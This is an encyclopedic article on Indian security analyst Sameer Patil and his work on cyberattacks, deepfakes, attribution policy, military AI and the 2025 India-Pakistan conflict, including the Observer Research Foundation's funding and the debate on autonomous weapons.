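# Sameer Patil on artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and Indian national security

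## Patil's career and the body of work

Sameer Patil is an Indian security analyst who writes on terrorism, cyberattacks, military technology and artificial intelligence. He works from the Mumbai office of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a public policy think tank, and directs its Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology. Earlier he served in the National Security Council Secretariat, the government body that prepares advice for India's National Security Council.

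Patil approaches AI as a security analyst. He writes about who might use it against India, how much damage they could do, and what the Indian state should do about it. He is not a computer scientist and does not work in AI safety research, the technical field concerned with making AI systems behave as their developers intend. His writing is of interest mainly because he has worked on security matters inside the government of a large developing country that borders two nuclear-armed rivals, and he now tries to influence that government from outside.

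The institutions Patil works with do not present him as an AI specialist, and none of their profiles of him mentions AI by name. ORF Middle East's *Sameer Patil* page comes closest, with a line about the geopolitics of emerging technologies and their impact on warfare. His previous employer, the Mumbai foreign policy think tank Gateway House, listed his expertise as international security and conflict, cyber-security, defence business and counter-terrorism.

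### From Jawaharlal Nehru University to ORF

Patil holds an MPhil and a PhD in international politics from Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi, according to *Dr Sameer Patil*, a profile by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The Gateway House profile lists only an MA and the MPhil, so he may have finished the doctorate after he left government.

At the National Security Council Secretariat, Patil was an Assistant Director, a working-level post, and handled the counter-terrorism and regional security desks. According to an author note from his Gateway House years, which the Australian bookseller Abbey's carries, he also handled the Kashmir desk and attended the first rounds of the India-US and India-UK Strategic Intelligence Dialogues. India began these talks after gunmen from the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba killed more than 160 people in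 Mumbai in November 2008. So his training in security policy was in terrorism, Pakistan and intelligence sharing, some years before AI became a topic in that field.

He then moved to Gateway House as a fellow in international security studies. There he took part in India-Canada and India-UK dialogues on cyber issues, both in the Track 1.5 format, which brings together officials and outside experts. The pieces listed on his Gateway House page are short commentaries, mostly on events of 2013: a Chinese incursion into the Depsang valley in the Himalayas, the launch of India's first home-built aircraft carrier, and a leaked Pakistani report on the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. One covers the rise of China's arms industry. Cyber security later became a larger part of his work. In 2019 the Australian government gave him a Canberra Fellowship.

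ORF's own *Sameer Patil* page lists him as director of its security and technology centre and places him in Mumbai. The World Economic Forum's *Sameer Suryakant Patil* page, which carries a 2026 copyright line, gives the same title. People often describe him as a senior fellow at ORF in New Delhi, but the title is out of date and the city is wrong. South Asian Voices' *Sameer Patil* page still lists him as a senior fellow, and a 2024 ORF volume on future warfare listed him as senior fellow and deputy director of ORF Mumbai. RUSI has "Deputy Director, ORF Mumbai" in the heading and his current title in the text below, presumably because nobody updated the heading.

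He also sits on the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Cybersecurity and on the advisory board of RUSI's Global Partnership for Responsible Cyber Behaviour, which studies how states ought to act in cyberspace. He supervises dissertations at the Naval War College in Goa. According to Aspen Digital's *Sameer Patil* page, he advised an Indian member of parliament on a private member's bill about "cyber hygiene and digital civics", meaning safe habits and good conduct online. Legislators outside the government introduce such bills, which almost never become law in India. These roles are decent evidence that other specialists take him seriously on cyber policy, but weaker evidence that they do so on AI, which is not the main focus of any of the roles.

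### The Secretariat and CERT-In

The National Security Council is the forum in which the prime minister and senior ministers consider threats to the country. The government created its Secretariat in the late 1990s to support the Council and two groups beneath it, the Strategic Policy Group of senior officials and the National Security Advisory Board of eminent people from outside government. The Secretariat's staff write papers for the Council and combine the intelligence that separate agencies collect, a job they took over from the older Joint Intelligence Committee. The National Security Adviser, currently Ajit Doval, heads the Secretariat. StratNews Global's *National Security Council Secretariat* programme describes how the Secretariat's role has expanded since the government reorganised the national security system.

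Patil knows from his time as an Assistant Director in government how threat assessments reach ministers and how agencies guard their information. But an Assistant Director does not set policy, and he left more than a decade ago, before the current wave of AI, so the job gives him no inside knowledge of how India handles AI today.

CERT-In, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, is separate from the Secretariat, which advises on India's policy. CERT-In belongs to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, and the Information Technology Act makes it the national agency for responding to cybersecurity incidents. Organisations report breaches to CERT-In, which analyses them, issues alerts and advisories, and coordinates the response, for example when a hospital's or bank's systems go down. None of Patil's profiles lists a post there.

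### ORF, its funders and the government

ORF was founded on 5 September 1990, and its first project brought economists and policymakers together behind an agenda for economic reform. The Eurasia Review's *Observer Research Foundation* page describes it as a private, not-for-profit think tank set up "to influence public policy formulation", and the Global Policy Journal's *Partners* page describes influencing policy as its "fundamental objective". In its own publications, ORF describes its analyses as non-partisan and independent. An organisation that aims to influence policy can still produce such analyses, but it helps to keep that aim in mind when reading them.

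The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) has its origins close to Reliance Industries, the Ambani family's oil, retail and telecoms conglomerate. *Readiness and Reliance* (2019), an investigation of ORF by the Indian magazine *The Caravan*, opens with Reliance's founder, Dhirubhai Ambani, wanting his own newspaper in the late 1980s after the *Indian Express* had accused his company of manipulating its share price and evading duties. The result was the *Observer of Business and Politics*, first printed in December 1989. Baljit Kapoor, a founder member of ORF and still a trustee, had left the *Times of India* the month before to become senior vice president of the Observer newspaper group. Two of ORF's eight currently listed trustees hold senior Reliance posts. Jagannatha Kumar, the honorary treasurer, is chief executive of the Reliance Foundation, and B. Srinivasan is a group president at Reliance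 Industries.

Reliance Industries appears in 35 of the 36 quarters covered by the Observer Research Foundation's published list of domestic contributions from April 2016 to March 2025. In the financial year from April 2024 to March 2025, it gave ₹225 million (about $2.7 million) of the roughly ₹370 million listed. It was also that year's only domestic donor of core funding, which an organisation can spend as it likes. The other domestic donors all paid for particular projects. They included the Indian arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco, which gave ₹85 million, India's Ministry of External Affairs, which gave ₹15.5 million, and the Indian arm of the US arms maker Lockheed Martin, which gave nearly ₹9 million.

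The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) lists foreign contributions separately and has published them up to March 2026. They came to about ₹185 million in the same twelve months to March 2025, so Reliance supplied around two-fifths of all the contributions that ORF disclosed. In the following year, the Gates Foundation gave nearly two-thirds of the foreign total. Several smaller donors are more relevant to Patil's subjects. Microsoft gave ₹7.5 million in 2024-25 and Google gave ₹4.3 million in May 2025. The US chip designer Qualcomm and General Atomics, which makes military drones, have both contributed in recent years, as have the US State Department and the British foreign office. The Hewlett Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* page records a grant to build up ORF's Cyber Initiative.

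ORF has also received Chinese money. In the newspaper report *ORF too got China fund*, Singh (2020) used ORF's own donor list to count ₹17.6 million from the Chinese consulate in Kolkata in 2016 and 2017. Huawei's Indian subsidiary gave ₹1 million in late 2016. Patil was still at Gateway House then.

On the available evidence, this funding should not much affect how people read Patil's work. The lists do not tie any grant to his centre, and the donors' interests conflict. But he writes about arms technology, telecoms networks as critical infrastructure (systems whose failure would harm the whole country) and competition between American and Chinese technology companies, and firms in each of those businesses have paid ORF. Where one of his recommendations would suit a donor, it should be judged on the reasons given for it, as anyone's should.

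ORF's tie to the government is harder to quantify. The foreign ministry gave it ₹52 million for projects in 2023-24 and less in 2024-25, when the ministry's project money was only about four per cent of domestic contributions. The ministry's main link with ORF is the Raisina Dialogue, India's leading foreign policy conference, which ORF organises with the ministry every year. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, put attendance in 2026 at over 3,000 people from 120 countries. ORF depends on the ministry's cooperation for its best-known event, so it has some reason to avoid a quarrel with it. But ORF's analysts are not government spokesmen, and Patil's articles are not statements of Indian policy.

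### What he has written, and what counts as his

Patil's only single-author book is *Securing India in the Cyber Era* (Routledge, 2022), which covers cyber threats to India and the country's defences against them. It is the best evidence of his settled views because he had room to make a full argument without co-authors. He wrote it before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so his views on generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, have to be drawn from later, shorter pieces.

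His edited volumes need more care as evidence of his views. ORF's profile lists *Moving Forward EU-India Relations* (2017), on security dialogues between Europe and India, and *The Making of a Global Bharat* (2024). The edited volume that matters for AI is the 2024 collection on future warfare, which he edited with his ORF colleague Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan. Editors pick the topics and contributors but need not agree with what the contributors write, and good editors often commission people they disagree with. Only the parts that Patil signed are therefore evidence of his opinions. Where he signed jointly, both signatories share the credit, because an outsider cannot tell who supplied which point. The idea for the volume was not his alone either, since it follows *Future Warfare and Technology* (2022), an earlier collection that Rajagopalan edited without him.

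ORF's other work on AI calls for the same caution, because treating everything Patil's centre publishes as his own would credit him with technical arguments he never made. The centre employs people who know the technology better than he does. One is Prateek Tripathi, an associate fellow with two master's degrees in physics, who published an article on quantum codebreaking in September 2026. ORF Middle East's profile page, *Prateek Tripathi*, gives his field as quantum technology and AI and their uses in defence. Other AI work at ORF has no visible connection with Patil. For instance, the MacArthur Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* page records a $50,000 grant in 2026 towards a policy brief on AI for inclusion.

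Most of Patil's writing on AI is in short commentaries for ORF and newspaper articles, including several on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. He usually writes these within days or weeks of an event. They show clearly what he thought of it at the time and what he wanted the government to do, but they seldom have space for evidence or objections. Their dates matter because his views may have changed since. He also still writes about counter-terrorism and regional security, including for South Asian Voices on India's strategy towards Afghanistan since the Taliban's return in August 2021.

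Interviews are the weakest evidence of Patil's positions. According to the author note at Abbey's, newspapers and agencies such as *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters have regularly featured his views on Indian security. In such stories the reporter chooses the question and usually prints a sentence or two of the answer. Such a quotation can confirm a position Patil has argued for elsewhere, but it is a poor basis for attributing a new one to him.

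## Cyberattacks, deepfakes and India's defences

Most of what Patil has written about cyber threats does not concern AI. *Securing India in the Cyber Era* (Patil, 2022) covers critical infrastructure, digital payments, the dark web and cyber diplomacy but has no chapter on AI, and a policy brief he wrote in 2023 does not mention it. He turns to AI in an August 2023 article on deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. The article largely applies his account of hacking to this new tool. China is again the main adversary, and the dispute is again over the Himalayan border.

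### Who attacks, and what they want

Patil treats cyberattacks as an extension of rivalry between states. In the book's opening chapter, he writes that countries have come to depend on computer networks and that their adversaries exploit that dependence to steal data and disrupt critical infrastructure. All the major powers now have units that look for weaknesses in each other's systems. One of his examples is the December 2020 theft of the tools that FireEye, an American security company, used to test its clients' defences. Breaches at several US government departments followed, and American officials blamed Russia.

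In *Cybersecurity Threats to Regional Stability in the Asia-Pacific*, a brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network in Seoul, Patil (2023) describes the different motives of attackers in Asia. China targets countries with which it has territorial disputes, and he reads its attacks as a mixture of coercion and retribution. North Korea wants money, because sanctions have cut it off from the financial system. Patil cites an estimate by the blockchain data company Chainalysis that hackers linked to the regime stole $1.7 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022, and he says the proceeds help pay for nuclear weapons and missiles. Iran attacks Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United States. Attacks from Russia are less common in the region, though a Russia-based gang reportedly stopped work at Japan's busiest port for two days in July 2023. The remaining attackers are criminals with no political aim, who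 tend to target organisations with poor defences.

China is India's main cyber attacker. Patil says that Chinese operations against India intensified after the border stand-off that began in May 2020, and he lists intrusions into the power grid and the late 2022 attack on the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS), a large government hospital in Delhi. In July 2023 he wrote an Observer Research Foundation article on China's growing cyber espionage against India. In a podcast interview, *Indian Intelligence & Cyber*, he recalled that the two countries were friendly when they emerged as modern states in the late 1940s, but that relations began to unravel by the late 1950s.

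Pakistan has a secondary role in this account. The headline of a February 2022 commentary by Patil, listed by the Observer Research Foundation, describes it as China's proxy in cyberattacks on India. Official Indian strategy also once treated Pakistan as the more immediate threat, in cyberspace as elsewhere, but now focuses increasingly on China, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

The evidence that China was responsible varies from case to case. The American security company Recorded Future linked the grid intrusions to Chinese state-sponsored groups. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *China-India Brief #230* also cites reports by another company, CyFirma, of espionage by groups tied to the Chinese state, and notes that Beijing denies involvement. The evidence does not show that the intrusions caused a blackout. When the power failed in Mumbai in October 2020, India's power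 minister blamed human error and rejected talk of a Chinese attack. Patil's brief claims only that the intrusions occurred.

His case on AIIMS is weaker because he relies on a newspaper report that the attack "originated from China", which may mean only that investigators traced it to a server there. As Patil explains in the book, a server's location proves little because attackers usually route their traffic through machines in several countries. The government never named a culprit. Basu (2024) recounts in *International Cyber Incidents* that a minister told parliament that significant forces had planned the attack, but the minister also said that the hospital had failed to separate its networks properly.

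### The weaknesses and the remedies

The weakness Patil stresses most is the difficulty of attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack and sometimes saying so in public. He calls this difficulty a "critical enabler" of attacks. States make attribution harder by working through hackers who are not formally on their payroll. This suits grey zone warfare, meaning hostile action short of open war, because a victim that cannot prove who attacked it has trouble justifying a response.

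In an excerpt from the book that Gateway House published in January 2022, Patil says the big gap in Indian policing is in the forensic skills needed to investigate cybercrime and the dark net, the hidden part of the internet where criminals sell drugs, stolen data and hacking tools. He wants dedicated police units, more work with foreign police forces, and help from cryptocurrency exchanges and virtual private network companies.

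Patil acknowledges that the police have achieved little against these markets. After American agents closed the Silk Road drugs market in 2013, a successor soon opened, and when they closed that one in 2014, others appeared within hours. He also cites a United Nations study of people who had bought drugs on sites that were later shut down. More than half said the crackdowns had not affected them, and only nine per cent had stopped using such sites. These figures are a reason to doubt that closing more markets would help much, but they are less of an objection to training investigators, who can still build cases against individual sellers if the market moves.

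The 2023 brief asks more of governments across the region. It recommends that they:

- agree a common position on responsible state behaviour, including attribution and the right to self-defence against state-sponsored cyberattacks
- share intelligence about dark net crime and learn to trace cryptocurrency
- rehearse attacks on critical infrastructure and keep a common store of malware samples
- set up a regional cybersecurity agency to work with national response teams such as CERT-In

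The rehearsals are the most practical of these, because a government can run them alone and learn where its systems fail. The regional agency is the least likely to happen. Patil writes in his brief that Japan, South Korea and Australia side with the United States on cyber policy, while Myanmar, Thailand and Cambodia work more closely with China. He does not say whether China would be a member. The agency would struggle to investigate Chinese attacks if China belonged to it, but several of China's neighbours would see it as an American bloc if China were left out.

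### The deepfake warning

In August 2023 Patil and Shourya Gori, then an intern at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), published *Deep fake, disinformation, and deception*. An ORF index page lists the article twice, once with Priya Shah as co-author, but the article itself lists Gori.

To make a deepfake, a developer trains a model on pictures or recordings until it can reproduce a face or a voice, and a user then supplies the words or movements. Patil and Gori say little about this process and focus on how cheap and easy it had become. Their example is a pair of videos from 2022 in which invented newsreaders for an outlet called Wolf News promoted the Chinese Communist Party's line on American gun violence and on a US-China summit. Whoever made the videos had used a commercial service from Synthesia, a British company. Patil and Gori acknowledge that hardly anyone watched them.

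Fakes depend on others to spread them, and the article's best example of this comes from India. In May 2023 social media accounts, some of them verified, shared a probably AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, and several mainstream Indian television channels then broadcast it. Whether people believe a fake depends heavily on what they can check it against. Patil and Gori argue that deepfakes of the Ukrainian and Russian presidents telling their troops to lay down their arms caused confusion in 2022 because there was no credible reporting from the ground, even though the Volodymyr Zelenskyy deepfake was fairly crude.

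They also describe the "liar's dividend", where a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist. Some defendants from the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol tried this in court and failed.

One of their examples, that a deepfake of President Ali Bongo of Gabon convinced soldiers to attempt a coup in 2019, is probably wrong. Nobody has shown that the video was a deepfake. Bongo had suffered a stroke, which would explain why he looked odd, and he later appeared in public. If the video was genuine, the episode is better evidence for the liar's dividend than for the power of fakes, because people distrusted a real recording.

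Patil and Gori treat deepfakes as a national security matter because of who might use them. Disinformation, false information spread to deceive, is already a grey zone tactic, and they argue that it has a large role in China's military thinking. As they describe it, the Chinese concept of "intelligentised warfare" involves attacking an opponent's ability to think and decide. A fake that circulates during a crisis could mislead commanders and ministers as well as the public. Accounts linked to China had spread misleading claims about the Galwan Valley, where Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in June 2020, and Pakistani accounts had sometimes amplified them. Patil and Gori admit that India had not yet seen a Chinese deepfake, but they thought it "may be just a matter of time".

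Patil and Gori's most specific evidence is a claim by New Kite Data Labs, an American analytics firm, that Speech Ocean, a Beijing company with clients tied to the Chinese military, was paying people in Punjab and in Jammu and Kashmir to record set phrases. They suggest that the recordings could help to train deepfakes, but acknowledge that nobody knows their purpose. The inference is weak because companies routinely buy such recordings to help ordinary speech recognition cope with local accents, and faking an Indian general requires recordings of that general, which are easy to find online. Regional samples would be more useful for inventing a convincing local villager or soldier, or for listening in on real ones.

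The article has almost nothing on remedies. The authors say that policymakers should stay alert and India should be "proactive", but they do not propose labels for AI-generated content, duties for social media companies or an official service to check suspect videos. The brief that Patil published two months later describes Chinese disinformation about Covid-19 at some length, but none of its four recommendations deals with disinformation.

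### The 2024 election and the Pahalgam crisis

India's general election in the spring of 2024 was an early test of whether AI-generated fakes would crowd out real information, and on the whole they did not. Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard, who study misinformation in India, collected messages from WhatsApp users in Uttar Pradesh in the run-up to the campaign and found AI-generated content in only about one per cent of those that had gone viral. Their sample came from one state and could not show how persuasive the few fakes were, but it is evidence against a flood of them.

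Deepfake videos circulated during the campaign in which the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh seemed to criticise Prime Minister Narendra Modi. But one of the campaign's most damaging fakes needed only ordinary editing. It was a clip in which the home minister, Amit Shah, seemed to promise an end to reserved jobs and college places for disadvantaged castes. Much of the AI in the campaign was also used openly. The DMK, a party in Tamil Nadu, had a digital avatar of its late leader M. Karunanidhi address supporters. The article had warned mainly about hostile states, so the election does not refute that warning, but it does count against the broader claim that AI was already subduing the flow of authentic information.

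Events the following spring came much closer to what Patil and Gori had feared. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, a resort in Indian-administered Kashmir. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries fought for four days. During the fighting, a deepfake showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. Hundreds of thousands of people saw it, and several Indian news outlets repeated it, much as Indian channels had done with the Pentagon picture two years earlier. All the conditions the article describes were present: a crisis, little reliable reporting and broadcasters in a hurry.

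There is no sign, though, that China made the video, and its message was one that many Indian viewers wanted to hear. A government watching for enemy propaganda could easily miss such a fake, or be in no rush to correct it. AI was also only part of the problem, since people passed off old war footage and video game clips as scenes of the fighting.

The same crisis produced claims about hacking that were just as hard to check. According to the Stimson Center, Pakistani media reported that the country's military cyber wing had disrupted a communications network in India, affecting power distribution and government websites, while hackers sympathetic to India leaked data from Pakistan's tax authority. The Indian government denied a viral claim that a Pakistani cyberattack had knocked out 70 per cent of India's electricity grid. Claims about cyberattacks can themselves be disinformation, and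 if a government never says who carried out an attack, the public has no official attribution to check them against.

### Should India name its attackers?

Arindrajit Basu, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, argues that India should sometimes publicly name those behind cyberattacks. He first argued this in the 2024 volume on future warfare that Patil co-edited, and revised the piece for ORF that November. Basu writes that India had not, at that point, ever publicly blamed a specific government or group for a specific international cyber incident. It came closest in 2018, when newspapers described a CERT-In report to the National Security Council Secretariat. The report attributed 35 per cent of attacks on official Indian websites to China and 17 per cent to the United States. If such counts record only where the traffic came from, they are weak evidence of who was responsible, as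 the American figure suggests.

Basu borrows a list of possible aims for naming a culprit from the scholars Florian Egloff and Max Smeets. The obvious one is deterrence, though he accepts that most analysts doubt naming deters anyone unless punishment follows. Even sanctions may not outweigh what a state gains from espionage, and freelance hackers at arm's length from Pakistan's government have little to lose. More modestly, publishing the evidence forces attackers to change their methods and shows other network owners what to fix. It can also strengthen international norms, help India's partners and support a prosecution.

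He then describes four options for India. Prosecutors can charge individual hackers under Indian law, which requires strong evidence and does not by itself hold a state responsible. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and the foreign ministry can accuse a state under international law, which would matter if India wanted to justify countermeasures. A senior minister can make a purely political accusation with no legal standard of proof, as Indian ministers often do when they blame Pakistan for terrorism. Or the government can acknowledge a report by a private company such as Recorded Future without confirming or denying it. Basu says India should publish its view of how international law applies and what evidence it would require before it makes any legal accusation, or others will see the accusation as political.

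The case against public attribution is mostly about risk. A government that names the wrong culprit loses credibility, and one that publishes its proof may reveal how it gathers intelligence. India also has to consider escalation with China or Pakistan. RUSI's *Public Cyber Attribution in the Global South* finds that developing countries in general are, like India, warier of public attribution than Western ones, partly because of their foreign policy goals and partly because they see Western double standards. Basu's argument is most convincing on resilience. Hospitals and power companies can use technical evidence about an attack whether or not it deters the attacker, and CERT-In could give them much of it without naming a country.

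Patil's own position is harder to establish. In their introduction to *Future Warfare and Critical Technologies*, Rajagopalan and Patil (2024) write that India "cannot afford not to use" public attribution when it would be effective, but they are closely paraphrasing Basu, so the sentence is poor evidence of their own views. A footnote in Basu's essay is better evidence. There he credits an October 2023 conversation with Patil for the point that naming an attacker does not advertise a failure of a country's defences. In his brief of the same month, Patil asks Asian governments to work out a common position on attribution. Both suggest that he is sympathetic to public attribution. He has not said in print which of Basu's four options India should use, or that it should have named China over AIIMS or the grid.

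### Claude Mythos and access to AI defences

Patil wrote this before AI systems were much good at hacking. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Selected organisations received it so that they could secure their own software. India, which was not on the first access list, tested financial software for weaknesses, and some Indian organisations gained access in June. Patil does not appear to have commented on Mythos.

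One reading is that the episode exposed unequal access to defence. Organisations with Mythos could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar, while those without it had to wait. India would have benefited somewhat, because its banks run much of the same software as banks elsewhere and receive the same repairs. But nobody abroad has much reason to check software written in India for Indian payment systems. None of Patil's proposals covers this problem. Shared malware samples help defenders recognise attacks that have already happened, whereas Mythos was valuable for finding flaws that nobody had yet used. India's dependence on foreign AI also raises questions well beyond cybersecurity.

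Another view is that people exaggerated the danger. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic also released a model of the same class for general use that month, with safeguards, so India was excluded only briefly.

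The exclusion still mattered, because a few weeks' head start is useful when the ability to exploit flaws has jumped. But early access to Mythos would not have made up for poor maintenance. According to the government, the attackers at AIIMS took advantage of a poorly segmented network, which the hospital could have fixed without AI.

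## AI and the changing conduct of war

Patil's fullest statement on how technology is changing war is the four-page introduction to *Future Warfare and Critical Technologies*, the 2024 volume he edited with Rajagopalan. He has since written alone about the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, focusing mostly on hacking and propaganda. He has published very little on drones or on weapons that use AI.

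### Five generations of warfare

Rajagopalan and Patil argue that new technology keeps changing how people fight. To show this they borrow a scheme that divides warfare into five generations:

- **First:** people fight hand to hand, and strength, skill and numbers decide the outcome.
- **Second:** firepower lets a weaker side impose its will on a stronger one.
- **Third:** armies slip through enemy lines and win by manoeuvre.
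- **Fourth:** terrorists and other proxies do much of the fighting, far from any front line, and try to sway the decisions of the enemy's leaders.
- **Fifth:** the attacker distorts how a whole population sees the world and what it fears, perhaps without the victims noticing.

The American writer William Lind and four military officers described four generations of warfare in 1989, and later writers added a fifth.

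Rajagopalan and Patil conclude that war and peace have become harder to tell apart, because states increasingly use proxies and grey zone tactics instead of open attack. They also conclude that the physical and virtual battlefields are merging, as cyber tools, AI and augmented reality (which lays digital information over what a soldier sees) let states fight without bombs or bullets.

The scheme helps explain why Patil treats terrorism, hacking and deepfakes as parts of one subject. Indian planners who considered only Pakistan's tanks and aircraft would miss much of what Pakistan does against India.

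The generational scheme is much weaker as history. It defines one generation by weapons, another by tactics, and the rest by who is fighting or what is targeted, so AI has no obvious place in it. A drone swarm is a form of firepower, while a deepfake belongs to the fifth generation. New generations also do not replace old ones. Rulers used proxies and propaganda long before the machine gun, and Russia and Ukraine fight with artillery as well as drones. Rajagopalan and Patil partly allow for this by noting that nuclear weapons are regaining importance and offering the scheme as just one of several frameworks.

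The editors also say that the essays answer four questions: who or what are we fighting, where, how, and when? These are sensible questions for a planner, since the enemy may be a gang of hackers with loose ties to a government, and the target may be a power station far from the border. But the editors then summarise the essays one at a time, without sorting the answers by question. "When" may matter most to India, which has to decide at what point hostile acts in peacetime justify a military response, but the introduction doesn't include a test for this.

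### Autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. Rajagopalan and Patil report a "growing chorus of voices" calling for a global ban on the grounds that such weapons violate international humanitarian law. That law requires an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh likely civilian harm against military gain. Critics doubt that a machine can make either judgement. The editors observe that several countries are nonetheless rushing to deploy new military technologies.

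They describe this dispute without taking a side. They call the violation "purported", which keeps some distance from the case for a ban, but that word alone doesn't show that they oppose one. Patil does not appear to have returned to the question or written about India's position on rules for military AI.

India prefers to keep the discussion inside a United Nations group of government experts, which has moved slowly. The UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross wanted a treaty by 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). In October 2026, Singh wrote in *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* that governments were due to decide their next steps in November and that a reported Russian drone strike in Ukraine had given the debate new urgency.

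India has also stayed out of a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. It did not endorse the outcome of the 2024 meeting in Seoul. *AI in Warfare*, from the Indian military think tank CENJOWS, describes this approach as "wait and watch". At the next summit, in 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration, and India, China and the United States did not, according to *Military AI and the Urgency of Guardrails*, a Next IAS briefing for candidates in India's civil service exams.

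India's caution is understandable, because a rule that bound India but not China would leave India worse off. That argument is stronger against a binding treaty than against a summit declaration, which nobody can enforce. Some Indian analysts want the government to do more than wait. The Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025) argues that an outright ban is probably not feasible and recommends guidelines for responsible use instead.

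### The volume's essays on AI

Zachary Kallenborn, an American specialist in drones and unconventional weapons, writes about swarms, in which many drones coordinate their actions. Swarms are appealing because they provide large numbers of drones at low cost. He cites a 2012 master's thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School which found that eight drones could overwhelm a destroyer's defences, with four typically hitting the ship. But nobody can steer thousands of drones by hand, so a large swarm has to act mostly on its own.

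Kallenborn thinks current AI is too unreliable for this. Under certain conditions, changing a single pixel in an image has made a system mistake a stealth bomber for a dog. Because the drones in a swarm communicate, one drone's mistake can spread. If one mistakes a school bus for a tank and attacks it, others may do the same. Even if every sensor works properly, the swarm may misinterpret the combined data. He therefore regards swarms as potential weapons of mass destruction. He suggests export controls, international norms and better defences, but concedes that the software that turns ordinary drones into a swarm would fit on a thumb drive.

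Amoha Basrur, then a research assistant at Patil's centre, describes how generative AI could run war games, let soldiers talk to robots, and create artificial images for training target-recognition systems. In one demonstration, Bloomberg journalists gave 60,000 pages of material to a system that the US Air Force was trying out, and it answered questions about a war over Taiwan within seconds. But Basrur warns that models produce false information and that enemies could tamper with their training data. She also fears that rapid decisions without human oversight could escalate a crisis by mistake. She expected the main benefits at this stage to come in administration, logistics and training, and did not think AI should make decisions by itself yet.

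The American analyst Michael Depp argues that automation has advanced much further in the air and at sea than on land, and that ground forces will depend on those advances. A drone in open sky meets few obstacles, while a ground robot has to cope with mud, rubble, walls and frightened civilians. Ukraine has since shown that robots can attack on land. Joshi (2026) recounts in *AI in Modern Warfare* that it carried out an assault in December 2024 using only ground and aerial drones. The ground robots had support from the air, which fits Depp's argument.

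Laura Bruun, a researcher at SIPRI, writes that AI makes it harder to distinguish an accident from a violation of the laws of war. When a strike kills civilians, investigators need to know whether the attacker intended it, was careless, or made a mistake despite taking proper care. If software helped to choose the target, the error may have a cause that its operators could not have foreseen. A reckless commander could also blame the software. Bruun concludes that armed forces need to understand these risks better to obey the law and hold people accountable.

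Patil and his co-editor, Rajagopalan, add a clear opinion of their own to only one of these four essays, Bruun's. They call it "a precautionary tale" for the use of all critical technologies in war, which puts them on record in favour of caution, but they do not say what precautions they want. They mostly summarise the other essays. Their summary of Kallenborn's includes his forecast that swarms will spread unevenly but leaves out the school bus and the other errors.

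### Operation Sindoor

In May 2025, after the Pahalgam attack, India struck Pakistan in Operation Sindoor. This was the first chance to compare the volume's ideas with a war India itself fought. In *From Missiles to Malware*, written for Taiwanese readers, Patil (2025) calls it the first India-Pakistan conflict in which cyberspace played an important role alongside conventional fighting. Pakistani hackers attacked government bodies, state companies and military sites, and routed some of the traffic through Bangladesh, Indonesia and Morocco. Deepfakes showed Prime Minister Narendra Modi and other leaders apologising for the operation. Patil repeats the common view that India had the upper hand militarily but failed to win the battle over public perception.

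A year later, in *Operation Sindoor at One*, Patil (2026) wrote that Pakistan's cyber activities "neither altered the battlefield dynamics nor changed the outcome". This counts against the view that the newest of the five generations of warfare is also the most decisive. He still thinks the campaign exposed an Indian weakness, because Pakistan combined hacking and propaganda smoothly while India mostly reacted.

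Patil's anniversary article gives an official estimate of 10 million intrusions but later says that 150 of 1.5 million attacks succeeded, and he does not explain the difference. Both totals come from Maharashtra Cyber, a state government agency, and neither is very informative, since one automated tool can make thousands of attempts. It would be more useful to know what the attackers obtained in the 150 successful attacks.

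Patil predicts that AI "will sharpen every existing weakness", making attacks harder to attribute and disinformation harder to counter. He wants the government to release the national cybersecurity strategy it has been preparing since 2020. He also wants closer cooperation between military and civilian cyber defenders, because the armed forces' cyber doctrine does not cover civilian critical infrastructure. He is now much clearer about naming attackers than he was in 2023. He praises Maharashtra Cyber for publicly blaming Pakistan and calls attribution "indispensable" to deterrence.

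Neither article contains much about drones, although Basrur (2025), in *The Use of Drones Marks a New Phase in India-Pakistan Hostilities*, calls them the primary weapon of choice for both countries. The Observer Research Foundation's topic page on drones lists a January 2024 article by Patil and his colleague Prateek Tripathi, but it is about air taxis and the need for a new drone policy.

Dinakar Peri, a former defence journalist, provides the best evidence on the drones in *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (2025). He reports that Pakistan at one point launched more than 600 at once. Most were small and meant to overload India's air defences or map their positions. India shot down most of them, helped by a network that linked the army's and air force's radars and weapons. Some of the most useful weapons were old anti-aircraft guns that the army had been waiting to replace. With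 new sights and shells that burst in the air, these guns destroyed cheap drones without wasting expensive missiles.

How much AI contributed is uncertain. Joshi reports that Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the operation, credited AI tools with improving surveillance, intelligence and precision targeting. The tools included programs for collating electronic intelligence and forecasting the weather. This is the army's assessment of its own equipment, and Peri's account of the fighting does not mention AI. Sahni describes software that helped officers make sense of information, not weapons that choose their own targets.

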